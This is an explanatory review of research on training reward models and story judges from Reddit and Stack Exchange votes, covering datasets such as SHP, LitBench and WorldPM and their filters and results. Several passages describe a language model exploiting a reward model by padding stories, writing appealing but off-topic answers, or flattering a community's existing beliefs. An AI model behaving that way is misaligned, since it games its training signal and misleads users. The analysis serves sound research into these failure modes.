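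There is good evidence that different subreddits' standards of helpfulness have a lot in common. Movva and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the differences between comments' embeddings, using the same weights for every subreddit and leaving out the question. Its AUROC on Reddit was 0.77. A full reward model that was given the question reached 0.83, so the classifier achieved about four fifths of the reward model's improvement over chance. But Movva and colleagues kept only pairs with large score gaps, on which communities may be more likely to agree.

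Pooling subreddits can't remove a bias that most of them share, such as a preference for confident answers. It also doesn't give every community equal weight. Four subreddits supply more than half the pairs in SHP, and forums about gender and sexuality supply 52% of the training pairs in Kumar and colleagues' data. Without a limit like Movva and colleagues' 1,000 pairs per subreddit, the "common" standard may largely be that of a few busy forums. Reddit's users also don't represent the wider population, and pooling can't correct for that.

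The argument against pooling votes across subreddits is that some standards conflict, and their average may suit nobody. Suppose that members of one subreddit prefer a sourced answer to a casual one 80% of the time, and members of another prefer the casual answer 70% of the time. With equal numbers of pairs from each, the sourced answer wins 55% of the time overall. A reward model trained on the pooled votes without subreddit labels would score the sourced answer only 0.20 higher than the casual one. Separate models would score it 1.39 higher in the first subreddit and 0.85 lower in the second, and they would match 75% of the votes, compared with 55% for the pooled model.

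If every pair involved a conflict this sharp, adding the subreddit's name would raise accuracy by 20 points. The largest gain Kumar and colleagues found was 1.2 points, which is what we would expect if about 6% of pairs involved such a conflict and the rest involved none.

This estimate could be much too low, because a reward model can often infer the community from the question. A question about reviewer comments probably comes from an academic forum, and one about immigration may reveal the politics of the people it addresses. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the subreddit's name is redundant where including it brings no improvement. A model trained on pooled data may therefore have learned several local standards and switch between them. This would work well on Reddit questions, but a chatbot user may ask something that gives no hint of which standard to apply.

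None of these studies compared how two communities voted on the same pair of comments, which would be the most direct test for a conflict. r/AskHistorians and r/History receive different questions and answers, so a difference in which answers get more votes could come from the material as well as from the voters. An experiment could settle this by asking active members of both communities to vote on the same pairs.

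Keeping standards separate is also risky where they reflect political values. A model told that it is answering for r/Conservative or r/socialism may learn to say what that community already believes, which is hard to distinguish from flattery. Matching a community's preferred level of detail is much less risky. Movva and colleagues similarly suggest adapting to individuals' tastes in formatting but not to their politics.

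Even a separate standard for each subreddit would be an average over its voters. Community Alignment records who made each choice. Its annotators as a group strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. By adjusting for this one preference, they could predict an individual's choices slightly better after as few as 16 conversations. A similar analysis isn't possible with SHP or the dataset from Kumar and colleagues, because both contain each comment's total score but not the individual votes.

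## Can upvoted stories teach a model to judge fiction?

Readers' taste is a more reasonable standard for fiction than for legal or medical advice, because a story can't be wrong in the way advice can. Most research on votes and fiction uses r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where users write stories based on premises that others post. Each story is a top-level comment with its own score, so a popular prompt provides several scored stories on the same premise. Researchers first trained models to imitate the stories, and only later used the votes to train models to judge fiction.

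### Stories as examples

For *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), Fan, Lewis and Dauphin collected three years of prompts and stories through Reddit's API. They removed bot posts, deleted posts, announcements, moderators' comments and stories shorter than 30 words, the subreddit's own minimum. This left 303,358 stories averaging about 735 words. The prompts average 28 words, but some are very short, such as "The Mage, the Warrior, and the Priest". *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) reports 97,223 prompts, with an average of 2.8 stories each in the training portion.

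The training did not use votes, so a model learned from ignored and popular stories in the same way. The team also decided against ROUGE and similar measures of shared wording, because a good story need not resemble the one a particular user wrote. They measured how well a model predicted the next word of unseen stories and how closely its own stories fitted their prompts. They also paid people to compare stories from two models. Only this comparison tests which story is better, and it needs new judges for every new model.

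Developers still use the stories as demonstrations, sometimes filtering them by votes. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) ranks responses to prompts by score and keeps 25,000 high-scoring examples for training, whereas the LIMA team chose its 150 pieces by hand.

### Votes as labels

In *StoryER*, Chen, Vo and colleagues (2022) used Reddit votes to train a model to judge stories. They started with 193,842 stories from before March 2020 and dropped the most recent ones because they had had little time to collect votes. They kept stories of 200 to 800 words, then paired stories that had at least 50 upvotes with stories that had zero or fewer. Both stories in a pair had to share a prompt because fantastic premises tend to attract more votes. This produced 116,971 pairs from 63,929 stories.

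With a gap of at least 50 votes, a few stray votes are unlikely to have decided the label. But the team had no rule about which story was posted first, so a good story posted a day late could count as a bad one because hardly anyone read it. How serious this problem is depends on whether the counts include the author's automatic vote. If they do, a story with a count of zero got more downvotes than upvotes from readers. If they don't, it may have received no votes at all.

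The model gives each story a score between 0 and 1, and training uses this penalty:

penalty = max(0, s_low − s_high + 0.3)

If the popular story gets 0.7 and the unpopular one 0.5, the penalty is 0.1. Once the popular story leads by 0.3, the penalty is zero and the pair has no further effect, whereas the Bradley-Terry penalty keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero. When Chen and colleagues also trained the model on crowdworkers' ratings and comments about aspects such as the ending and the characters, it picked the popular story in 73.9% of held-out pairs, compared with 71.1% when it learned from the votes alone. Two earlier tools for detecting incoherent stories scored 48.7% and 53.1%, which is close to guessing. People rarely write incoherent stories, so coherence explains little about which ones become popular.

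Chen and colleagues also compared the votes with ratings from independent crowdworkers. Eight people rated each of 200 highly upvoted and 200 low-voted stories from 1 to 5. The researchers then kept only the 100 stories in each group whose ratings varied least. Among these 200 stories, the highly upvoted ones received higher ratings on average, and the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the ratings.

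The selection removed half the stories, including those that readers disagreed about most. A vote total is least likely to predict any one reader's opinion of those stories, so the check is good evidence only for stories that readers largely agree about and whose scores are very different.

The model did equally well on horror stories from another subreddit, r/shortscarystories, with a correlation of 0.58. Its scores made little sense outside Reddit. On average it gave 0.69 to highly upvoted stories from r/WritingPrompts and 0.35 to low-voted ones, but only 0.32 to children's books, 0.29 to a general collection of books and 0.23 to fairy tales. Fairy tales are presumably not worse than stories that Reddit users ignored or disliked, so it is much more likely that the model had learned what does well on r/WritingPrompts.

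### How LitBench chose its pairs

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) presents a more carefully filtered set of pairs from the same subreddit. The training stories date from before 2023 and the test stories from after January 2, 2023. This keeps the two sets separate and makes it less likely that the test stories were in a language model's initial training data.

They first removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens. They then formed pairs in which the winner led by at least 25% of its own upvotes. They also applied SHP's timestamp rule, so the winner is always the later story. Finally, they balanced the lengths of winners and losers.

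| | StoryER | LitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's upvotes | At least 50 | At least 14 |
| Loser's upvotes | 0 or fewer | At least 10 |
| Posting order | No rule | Winner posted later |
| Length of each story | 200 to 800 words | 50 words to 2,048 tokens |
| Balance of lengths | None | Winners longer as often as shorter |
| Pairs | 116,971 | 43,827 for training, 2,480 for testing |

The winner needs at least 14 upvotes because a lead of 13 to 10 is only 23% of the winner's total, which is too small to qualify. A lead of 14 to 10 qualifies but is weak evidence. If each voter were equally likely to choose either story, a split at least this uneven would happen more than half the time. Many of the losing stories have close to 10 upvotes, so the reliability of a label depends largely on how far ahead the winner is.

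Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories to see what kind wins. The winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, as in a story about a tyrant queen who defeats her opposition with absurd politeness. The losers were often dry or confusing, and one science-fiction story had too many characters to follow. The losers did not typically have bad grammar. These are the impressions of readers who knew which story had won, but they suggest that votes on fiction reflect more than polished prose.

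### Longer stories win more often

Before the last step, the longer story won in 65.25% of pairs, so a program could have picked the winner that often by length alone. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn to favor length, and a language model trained to maximize that reward model's scores could earn higher rewards by padding its stories.

Readers may prefer longer stories, or people who write more may also take more care. The timestamp rule could contribute too, since longer stories take more time to write and tend to be posted later. But the rule probably isn't the only cause, because StoryER had no such rule and its popular stories were still longer, averaging 491 words in the training set compared with 453 for the less popular ones. Fein and colleagues do not report how often the longer story won before they applied the rule, so it is hard to say how much of the bias the rule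 created.

Anyone who builds pairs from votes has to decide how to handle length. In the studies of subreddit standards described above, Movva and colleagues adjusted for it statistically, and Kumar and colleagues dropped pairs with very unequal lengths. Fein and colleagues sorted their pairs into 100 groups by the difference in length, then removed pairs until the distribution was symmetrical. For example, if the winner is about 100 words longer in 650 pairs and about 100 words shorter in 350, removing 300 pairs from the larger group leaves 350 of each, so length no longer helps to predict the winner.

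Because 65.25% of winners are longer, balancing the pairs by length removes at least 30.5% of them. It also prevents a model from learning that longer stories are better on average, if that is true on r/WritingPrompts. That is probably acceptable for a reward model, since padding is an easy way to exploit one.

### Do the filters help?

Fein and colleagues tested their filters by training the same small reward model, with 1 billion parameters, on different sets of pairs. Their description of these sets is confusing, because the one they call unfiltered uses the timestamp rule and the one they call lightly filtered does not. The caption to their results makes the most likely reading clear:

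| Training pairs | Number | Timestamp rule | Lengths balanced | Accuracy on the LitBench test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 upvotes and a minimum vote gap | 395,000 | No | No | 65% |
| Minimum vote gap and later winner | 1.03 million | Yes | No | 70% |
| All LitBench filters | 43,827 | Yes | Yes | Higher than both |

The model trained on the 1.03 million pairs strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. It must have learned something else too, because always choosing the longer story would be right only half the time on the balanced test.

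The smallest training set gave the best result, but the test pairs had gone through the same filters as that set. In both, the winner is always the later story and length is balanced, so the model was trained on the same kind of pair it was tested on. The experiment shows that the filters help a model predict other pairs that passed the same filters. Finding out whether they also bring the labels closer to what readers prefer would require testing all three models on pairs judged by independent readers.

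### What the LitBench scores measure

The best reward model that Fein and colleagues trained, based on Llama with 8 billion parameters, picked the story with more votes in 78% of test pairs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model they tested without special training, did so in 73%. They describe these figures as agreement with humans, but the test labels are vote totals, and nobody compared the two stories in each pair directly.

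Even the untrained models may have been predicting votes rather than judging quality. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts and used whichever worked best for each family of models. With three of the six, the model has to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, and it could do this correctly even if it would rate the other story higher for quality.

Newer results are somewhat higher. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B as a judge, using LitBench's pairs and about 6,000 comparisons of short Chinese greetings. The judge first writes criteria suited to the request, such as atmosphere for a scary story, and then picks a winner. It scored 80.7%, up from 68.8% before training. Wei and colleagues wrongly call LitBench's labels "expert-annotated". They also describe the scores as agreement with other companies' models, but the figures they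 list for those models match those in the original LitBench paper, so the 80.7% is almost certainly agreement with the votes.

Researchers now use LitBench alongside other data, as in *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). The paper's 60,000-pair training mixture combines LitBench's training pairs with data on chat, code, mathematics and safety, and LitBench's test set is one of its seven benchmarks. The resulting general-purpose judges do much worse on stories than the specialised judges.

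| Judge | Training | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Wei and colleagues | LitBench and greetings | 80.7% |
| Llama 8B, Fein and colleagues | LitBench | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No special training | 73.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | No special training | 70.2% |
| UltraRM-13B | Existing general reward model | 69.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Li and colleagues | Mixture that includes LitBench | 69.6% |
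| CE-RM-4B | Existing general reward model | 57.4% |

With 2,480 test pairs, the margin of error on a score of 78% is about 1.6 points, so the newest judge's lead is small but probably real. None of these papers tested a leading model from late 2026 on LitBench, so the table shows that training on votes helps small models predict votes, but not whether they would still beat the best general-purpose models.

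A comparison in *EnGRICH* suggests that judging a helpful answer and predicting votes on a story require different skills. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B only on people's written critiques of chatbot responses. Its accuracy rose from 71.3% to 74.3% on the benchmark those critiques came from, but fell from 67.0% to 63.8% on LitBench, which tests predictions of story votes. The smaller model they tried, Qwen3-4B, also got worse on LitBench.

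### Asking readers

Fein and colleagues ran one test with independent readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts, and the researchers ranked them with their best reward model. They showed the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked story for each prompt to 46 crowdworkers in the United States and Britain, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The crowdworkers chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task.

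This is reasonable evidence that the reward model learned to recognize qualities that people outside Reddit also like. The stories were new and machine-written, and the readers saw no votes. A model that had learned only Reddit's in-jokes or the habits of its regular authors would probably have done no better than chance. But the test used only 40 pairs, and judgments of the same pair are not independent, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower.

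The advantage is also small for such a favourable comparison. If the model's rewards follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 64 stories are typically about 4.7 standard deviations apart, whereas two random stories differ by only about 1.1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a split of 57 to 41 corresponds to a difference of ln(57/41), or about 0.33, in the stories' value to readers. If that difference grows in proportion to the model's reward gap, it would be about 0.08 for two random stories, and readers would choose the story the model scored higher only about 52% of the time.

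There are two reasons not to read too much into this estimate. The 64 stories came from the same two language models and may have been very similar, which would give readers little reason to prefer one over another. Readers also disagree about fiction. If two readers agreed on a pair of stories only 60% of the time, even a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would match an individual reader about 72% of the time.

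The study tests the reward model, not the labels it learned from. Its participants read no stories from Reddit, so it can't show how often readers would choose the upvoted story in a LitBench pair. StoryER's ratings come closer to measuring this, but only for stories with extreme scores and consistent ratings.

Other projects have relied on judges more directly. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,133 premises, each with one preferred story and three others. Four language models ranked the stories and people checked the result, or ranked the stories themselves when the models disagreed strongly. GPT-4o did best among existing judges, picking the preferred story 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Several reward models did worse than guessing. Xia and colleagues also found that reward models tend to favour machine-written stories over human ones.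 LitBench can't teach a model to correct this, because its pairs come from a forum for human writers and don't compare human stories with machine-written ones.

Xia and colleagues made little use of popularity in their training data. They labeled roughly 6,000 of about 100,000 pairs by the number of readers on Douban, a Chinese website. In another 30,000 or so, a person's story is labeled as better than a version that a language model deliberately weakened, for example by changing the ending.

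*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, in which 11 professional evaluators practice with the scoring rules for eight hours, then rate each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The texts in a pair are similar in length and free of grammatical errors. Testing a LitBench-trained reward model on these pairs would show how closely Reddit users' taste in writing matches that of trained readers.

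### How much of a vote can people put into words?

Unlike professional evaluators, voters don't work from written criteria. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a preference such criteria can capture in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, released in October 2026, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from seven fields, including mathematics, journalism and humour. It includes 96,000 stories from r/WritingPrompts with 5.7 million votes, and 384,000 jokes from r/Jokes with 76 million votes.

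For each task, the team compared two main kinds of model. The criteria model uses only a text's scores on a list of stated criteria. For stories, these include whether the prose reads smoothly aloud and whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages. A language model applies most of the criteria, and ordinary programs check the rest. The full model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, also takes the text itself as input and is trained on examples of which texts people preferred, so it can use patterns that nobody has described.

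The full model could gain an unfair advantage from clues unrelated to quality, such as hints in a story about when it was posted, since posting time affects votes. To find such clues, Spangher and colleagues scrambled the words of each text and tested whether a model could still predict the outcome. They also checked whether a feature merely accompanied something else that affected votes, as when horror prompts attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes, and asked a language model which features seemed irrelevant to quality. They then removed signatures and links from the texts, compared texts within groups that shared a feature such as length, or adjusted the models' scores statistically. To check their tests, they planted a footnote mark in 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones, and the tests detected it.

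The measure is again AUROC. On r/WritingPrompts, the criteria model scored 0.607 with 8 criteria and 0.665 with 144, and the team estimated that further criteria would raise it only to 0.668. The full model scored 0.792. Since guessing gives 0.5, the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%

This calculation uses the full model's score before the team corrected for all the irrelevant clues. Removing 70 of them lowered the score by 0.05, to about 0.74. If the criteria model's score stayed the same, that model's share would rise to about 69%. Spangher and colleagues give a range of 34% to 43% for the part that only the full model captures. A substantial part of the vote seems to depend on qualities missing from the criteria, but its exact size is uncertain.

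Preferences between jokes were easier to explain, though the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Stated criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference on r/Jokes, and the most useful were how shareable a joke is and whether it misleads the listener before a reveal.

Across all seven fields, community votes were the least articulable kind of preference, meaning that stated criteria captured the smallest share of what the full model could predict. Criteria captured more for gatekeepers' decisions, such as whether a conference accepts a paper, and the most for expert judges' selections, such as prizes. In fiction, criteria matched the full model at predicting which stories appeared on curated best-of lists. The gap between the criteria and the full model tended to be larger in tasks where more people took part in each judgment, with a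 correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks.

Spangher and colleagues relate this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which a group shares through its habits and revises too often for anyone to write down. For instance, regular readers of r/WritingPrompts may know which kinds of twist have become stale without being able to list them. Editors and prize juries often have to justify their choices to one another, which may push them towards reasons they can state.

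Exposure and herding could also explain the gap, because they affect votes and a text may contain clues to them that the tests missed, such as the recognisable style of an author with many followers. The full model would benefit from such clues, and their effect would look the same as that of taste that no one can describe. Spangher and colleagues claim to have shown only that the gap remains after they tested many other explanations, not that it is tacit knowledge.

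Whatever causes it, the gap affects which stories a model selects. When the full model and the criteria model chose different stories on the same r/WritingPrompts prompt, voters had favoured the full model's choice about 1.5 times as often as the criteria model's. Both models also ranked 22 stories about a necromancer, most of them machine-written. The criteria model's first choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with plenty of rising tension and a clear payoff. The full model's was a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's first choice around tenth. A developer who replaced the votes with a written checklist would probably get a model that favours noticeably different fiction.

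## Do reward models trained on Reddit votes produce better language models?

A reward model can predict Reddit votes well and still be of little use to a chatbot's developer, who needs it to recognise good answers to users' questions. Most studies train a reward model on votes and then test it on comparisons from other sources. Only a few then use it to train a language model and check whether that model's answers improve.

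### Votes as a cheap first stage

Comparisons by paid labellers are expensive, so a developer may have only a few thousand. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tested whether votes could help a model learn more from these comparisons. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they added a stage called preference model pretraining between a model's initial training on text and its training on labelled comparisons. In this stage, the model learns from millions of public pairs of texts what tends to separate better text from worse. It should then need fewer labelled comparisons to learn what a particular group of labellers wants.

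| Source | Which text counts as better | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | The comment with more upvotes | 1.1 million |
| Stack Exchange | The answer with the higher score, based on upvotes and the asker's acceptance | 5.8 million |
| Wikipedia | The version after an editor reverted suspected vandalism | 1.4 million |

Each Reddit pair was two chains of comments under the same post, identical except for the last comment. The pairs could therefore compare replies deep in a conversation, whereas SHP uses only top-level comments. The team removed deleted comments and bots, and used about 50 subreddits that it thought had the best data, including r/AskHistorians and r/SkincareAddiction. It left out r/AmItheAsshole because it overlapped with one of the team's tests. The team does not describe a minimum gap in votes for Reddit or a rule about which comment came first.

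The Stack Exchange score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted the answer. Paired answers needed different scores, so rounding excluded many pairs with similar upvote counts. For example, answers with 5 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they could form a pair only if the asker had accepted one of them.

The team then changed the form of the pairs. If A had beaten B, the model learned to score "GOOD: A" above "BAD: A", and "BAD: B" above "GOOD: B", so it judged each text separately instead of ranking the two. Averaged over several tests, this outperformed ordinary pairs by about 5 percentage points when the later training used 500 labelled comparisons, and by about 2 points when it used 5,000.

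Askell and colleagues suggest that a ranking learned from one source may be wrong for another, in which case the model has to unlearn it. They tested this with an artificial ranking of 676 symbols. Pretraining on a slightly scrambled version helped a model learn the correct ranking, but pretraining on a badly scrambled version was worse than no pretraining. Pretraining on votes could do similar harm if a community's preferences differed enough from the labellers'.

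### What the Reddit votes added

The team tested the reward models on the TL;DR comparisons, on HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday event) and on five sets of ethics questions. Models pretrained on any one of the three sources alone, including Reddit, needed fewer labelled comparisons to do well. The team studied the effect of model size using a mixture of the sources, about 70% of it from Stack Exchange. With 500 labelled comparisons, the mixture clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. With 5,000, it helped the larger models less.

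One experiment separated the effect of the Reddit votes from the effect of simply reading more Reddit text. The team pretrained models in three ways, then trained each on the TL;DR comparisons or HellaSwag:

| Pretraining on Reddit | Result, compared with no pretraining |
|---|---|
| Imitate the higher-voted comment | About the same |
| Score the higher-voted comment above the other | Better with very few labelled comparisons, worse with more |
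| Both | Consistently better |

This is good evidence that the votes helped, because imitation alone had almost no effect. But training only on the votes eventually made the models worse. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained this way learns superficial clues, such as length or how often certain words appear, and that imitating whole comments makes it learn more about the language.

They also tried keeping the higher-voted comment in each Reddit pair and replacing the other with one written by a language model. Compared with pretraining on the original pairs, pretraining on these gave clearly better results on HellaSwag, somewhat better results on the TL;DR comparisons, and mixed results on ethics. HellaSwag and the TL;DR comparisons both contain machine-written text, so the model may have benefited from learning to recognize it.

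All of these results concern the reward model. Askell and colleagues expected better reward models to improve reinforcement learning, but did not test this on a language model.

### Three forums compared

*WorldPM* gives the clearest comparison between Reddit and other forums. Wang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, then tested the resulting reward models on five benchmarks. The table also includes ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, and a model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site.

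| Training data | Human preferences | Correct answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics site only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Existing public reward model (ArmoRM) | 60.2 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 |

The human preferences come from visitors to LMArena. The next column averages five tests that pair a correct response with an incorrect one, on subjects such as mathematics and coding. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, with labels mostly from GPT-4. RewardBench and RM-Bench cover chat, reasoning and safety, and include responses that look good but contain errors.

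The Stack Exchange model scored highest of the three forum models on every benchmark, and came close to or beat ArmoRM on most of them. The Reddit model scored well above the Quora model on RewardBench but below it on RMB and on human preferences. On LMArena, the Reddit model picked the response people preferred only 55.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The model trained only on mathematics questions did about as well on general conversation as the one trained on all of Stack Exchange, so Reddit's subject matter probably isn't the main reason for the difference. A sense of what makes a good answer seems to carry over between subjects, and Stack Exchange's voters and stricter moderation may teach it more consistently. Reddit voters' liking for jokes and one-liners, if real, would also be a poor guide to what people want from a chatbot.

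However, the comparison may underestimate what carefully selected Reddit data can do. Wang and colleagues describe how they made pairs in detail only for Stack Exchange, so it is unclear which subreddits the Reddit pairs came from. A model would learn very different things from r/funny than from r/legaladvice. They also don't mention a timestamp rule for any forum, in either the main text or the appendix on pair-making. SHP has such a rule and uses subreddits where people value helpful answers, so a model trained on it might do better than the one in the Reddit row.

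Filtering the training pairs helped substantially on Quora but made little difference on Stack Exchange. The team scored the pairs with an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model and dropped those where the scores contradicted the votes. On Quora, training on the remaining pairs raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4 and the RMB score from 66.1 to 76.1. The team did not try this filtering on Reddit.

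A drawback of the filter is that the new model partly learns the old one's preferences. To study this, the team also trained models on the Stack Exchange pairs that the filter would discard. Training on the pairs where the filtering model disagreed most with the votes produced a score of 15.8 on RewardBench. Random errors in the labels would have produced a score near 50, so the model must have learned a consistent preference from these pairs, nearly the opposite of the benchmark's. Wang and colleagues therefore argue against treating such votes as noise. That seems right, but a developer whose users share the benchmark's preferences would still have good reason to leave those pairs out.

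Larger gaps in votes did not consistently improve results. The team sorted Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in net votes. On three of the five benchmarks, pairs that differed by only 1 or 2 gave results similar to those that differed by 11 or more. The pairs with the small gap did about 5 points worse on RewardBench and 4 points better on RM-Bench. Filtering for large score ratios worked better for SHP, but that test used Reddit votes and also limited the number of pairs per post.

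### Scaling up without Reddit

Wang and colleagues used only Stack Exchange for their main experiment. It had done best on the benchmarks, and a model trained on it was also the best overall at predicting preferences in the other datasets. They collected about 15 million pairs and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. The results are often relevant to votes in general, but they are not evidence that more Reddit data would help, because none of the pairs came from Reddit.

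More data reliably made the models better at spotting flawed answers, such as those that were off topic or had a planted factual error. On these tests, their loss, the same logarithmic penalty used in training, followed a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same percentage. On questions with a correct answer, the largest model improved on every test, while the smallest improved on none. But on tests of what people or GPT-4 preferred, more data did not help models of any size.

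This last result is discouraging for developers who want to use votes to make chatbots more helpful. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can now check many mathematical answers and computer programs automatically. They need reward models mostly for qualities that no program can check, and the extra votes did not help with those.

Length may explain part of this. Early in training, the models picked the winner in 82% of held-out Stack Exchange pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of those where the shorter one had. As training continued, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose steadily. The models were relying less on length, but GPT-4 and people on LMArena sometimes favour longer responses. When the team adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but more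 training data still did not help.

### Judging machine-written answers

A reward model trained on forum votes learns from pairs of answers written by people, but during RLHF it scores text from a language model. A language model's answer is usually fluent, polite and on topic even when it is wrong, so it may lack the flaws that separate a bad forum answer from a good one.

In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft trained a reward model with about 220 million parameters on votes alone, using 905,000 Stack Exchange posts. It gave low scores to ChatGPT's answers, although people preferred those answers to the top-voted human ones 57% of the time.

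They then added other kinds of training pair, each designed to teach one quality of a good answer. To test the models, they had several language models answer difficult questions that call for research and more than one point of view. At least three people compared each pair of answers.

| Training pairs | Agreement with the majority of annotators |
|---|---|
| Votes only | 38.3% |
| Plus off-topic answers, taken from related questions, as losers | 34.2% |
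| Plus ChatGPT answers written with and without search results | 56.5% |
| Plus ChatGPT answers with planted errors or irrelevant sources | 65.9% |
| Plus a ChatGPT merger of the two top-voted answers | 66.8% |

The votes-only model agreed with the annotators about 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the annotators compared answers from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, for example, they preferred GPT-4's 94% of the time, but the model agreed with them on only 28% of the pairs. It must have learned some preference from the votes that was misleading when applied to machine-written text.

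Adding ChatGPT's answers helped on this test but adding off-topic human answers did not, so the difference between human and machine writing is a likely cause. Some of the improvement may also come from the new training pairs resembling the test, since many answers in both came from ChatGPT or a similar model using search results.

Training on off-topic answers did fix another weakness. For questions from r/explainlikeimfive, Rosset and colleagues mixed the real answers with about 43 answers to related questions and asked each model to rank them all. They scored each model by averaging 1 divided by the rank it gave the top-voted answer. The votes-only model scored 0.11, equivalent to always ranking that answer ninth. The model also trained on off-topic answers scored 0.55, slightly better than always ranking it second. Voters rarely see answers to the wrong question, so a reward model trained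 only on votes has few examples from which to learn to reject them. A language model trained to maximise that reward model's scores might learn to write appealing answers that don't address the question, although Rosset and colleagues did not train one.

These failures are not inevitable. Wang and colleagues' Stack Exchange model also learned only from votes on human answers, yet it picked the preferred response 62.8% of the time on LMArena, where both responses are machine-written. It had about 30 times as many parameters and started from a much stronger language model, which probably helped it learn more than surface style. A Reddit model of the same size scored 55.1% on the same test. This suggests that the mismatch may be worse for Reddit comments, which tend to be more casual than Stack Exchange answers and so even less like a chatbot's.

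### Does the language model improve?

A reward model that scores higher on benchmarks may not produce a better chatbot. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the language model itself. The study trained Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, with DPO on one preference dataset at a time and tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks in six categories.

| Preference data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Coding | Instruction following | Average of all six categories |
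|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 56.6 | 45.1 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 62.2 | 40.3 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 500,000 | 67.4 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 | 43.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings | 60,908 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

SHP-2 raised the overall average by only 0.1 points and tied for ninth among the 14 datasets. Stack Exchange came sixth. UltraFeedback, which contains language model responses that GPT-4 rated on several separate qualities, came first. It raised the average by 4.2 points with about an eighth as many pairs as SHP-2.

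SHP-2's average changed little because larger changes in individual categories canceled out. Truthfulness rose by 5.6 points and coding fell by 4.8. Training on Stack Exchange also raised truthfulness and lowered coding, even though many of its questions are about programming. Instruction following, the category closest to general helpfulness, improved by only 1.4 points with SHP-2 and 0.4 with Stack Exchange.

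SHP-2 includes votes from both Reddit and Stack Exchange, so this does not test Reddit votes alone. Wang and colleagues' comparison suggests that the Stack Exchange portion was more useful. If so, Reddit votes alone might have done slightly worse.

Ivison and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO, which uses a separate reward model. With 60,908 Stack Exchange pairs, DPO left the average at 56.7, while PPO raised it to 57.3 and avoided the fall in coding performance. They did not try PPO with SHP-2, so a reward model might have made better use of the Reddit votes than DPO did.

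In another of their experiments, a reward model with a much higher benchmark score did not produce a better language model. They trained one 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on a mixture of six datasets, with just under a quarter of the pairs from Stack Exchange. The mixture raised the RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the language model trained with the mixture's reward model averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 for the one trained with the UltraFeedback reward model. Reddit's 77.0 on RewardBench in the three-forum comparison therefore shows little about how good a chatbot those votes would produce.

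The strongest evidence that votes can help comes from Wang and colleagues' work with Stack Exchange. They trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the company's own preference data, after first training one of them on the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They then used each reward model to train the language model QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark for the language model | Without the votes | With the votes |
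|---|---|---|
| Code | 56.6 | 64.5 |
| Instruction following | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Creative writing | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| Mathematics | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| Open questions | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| Arena Hard | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.9 | 91.0 |

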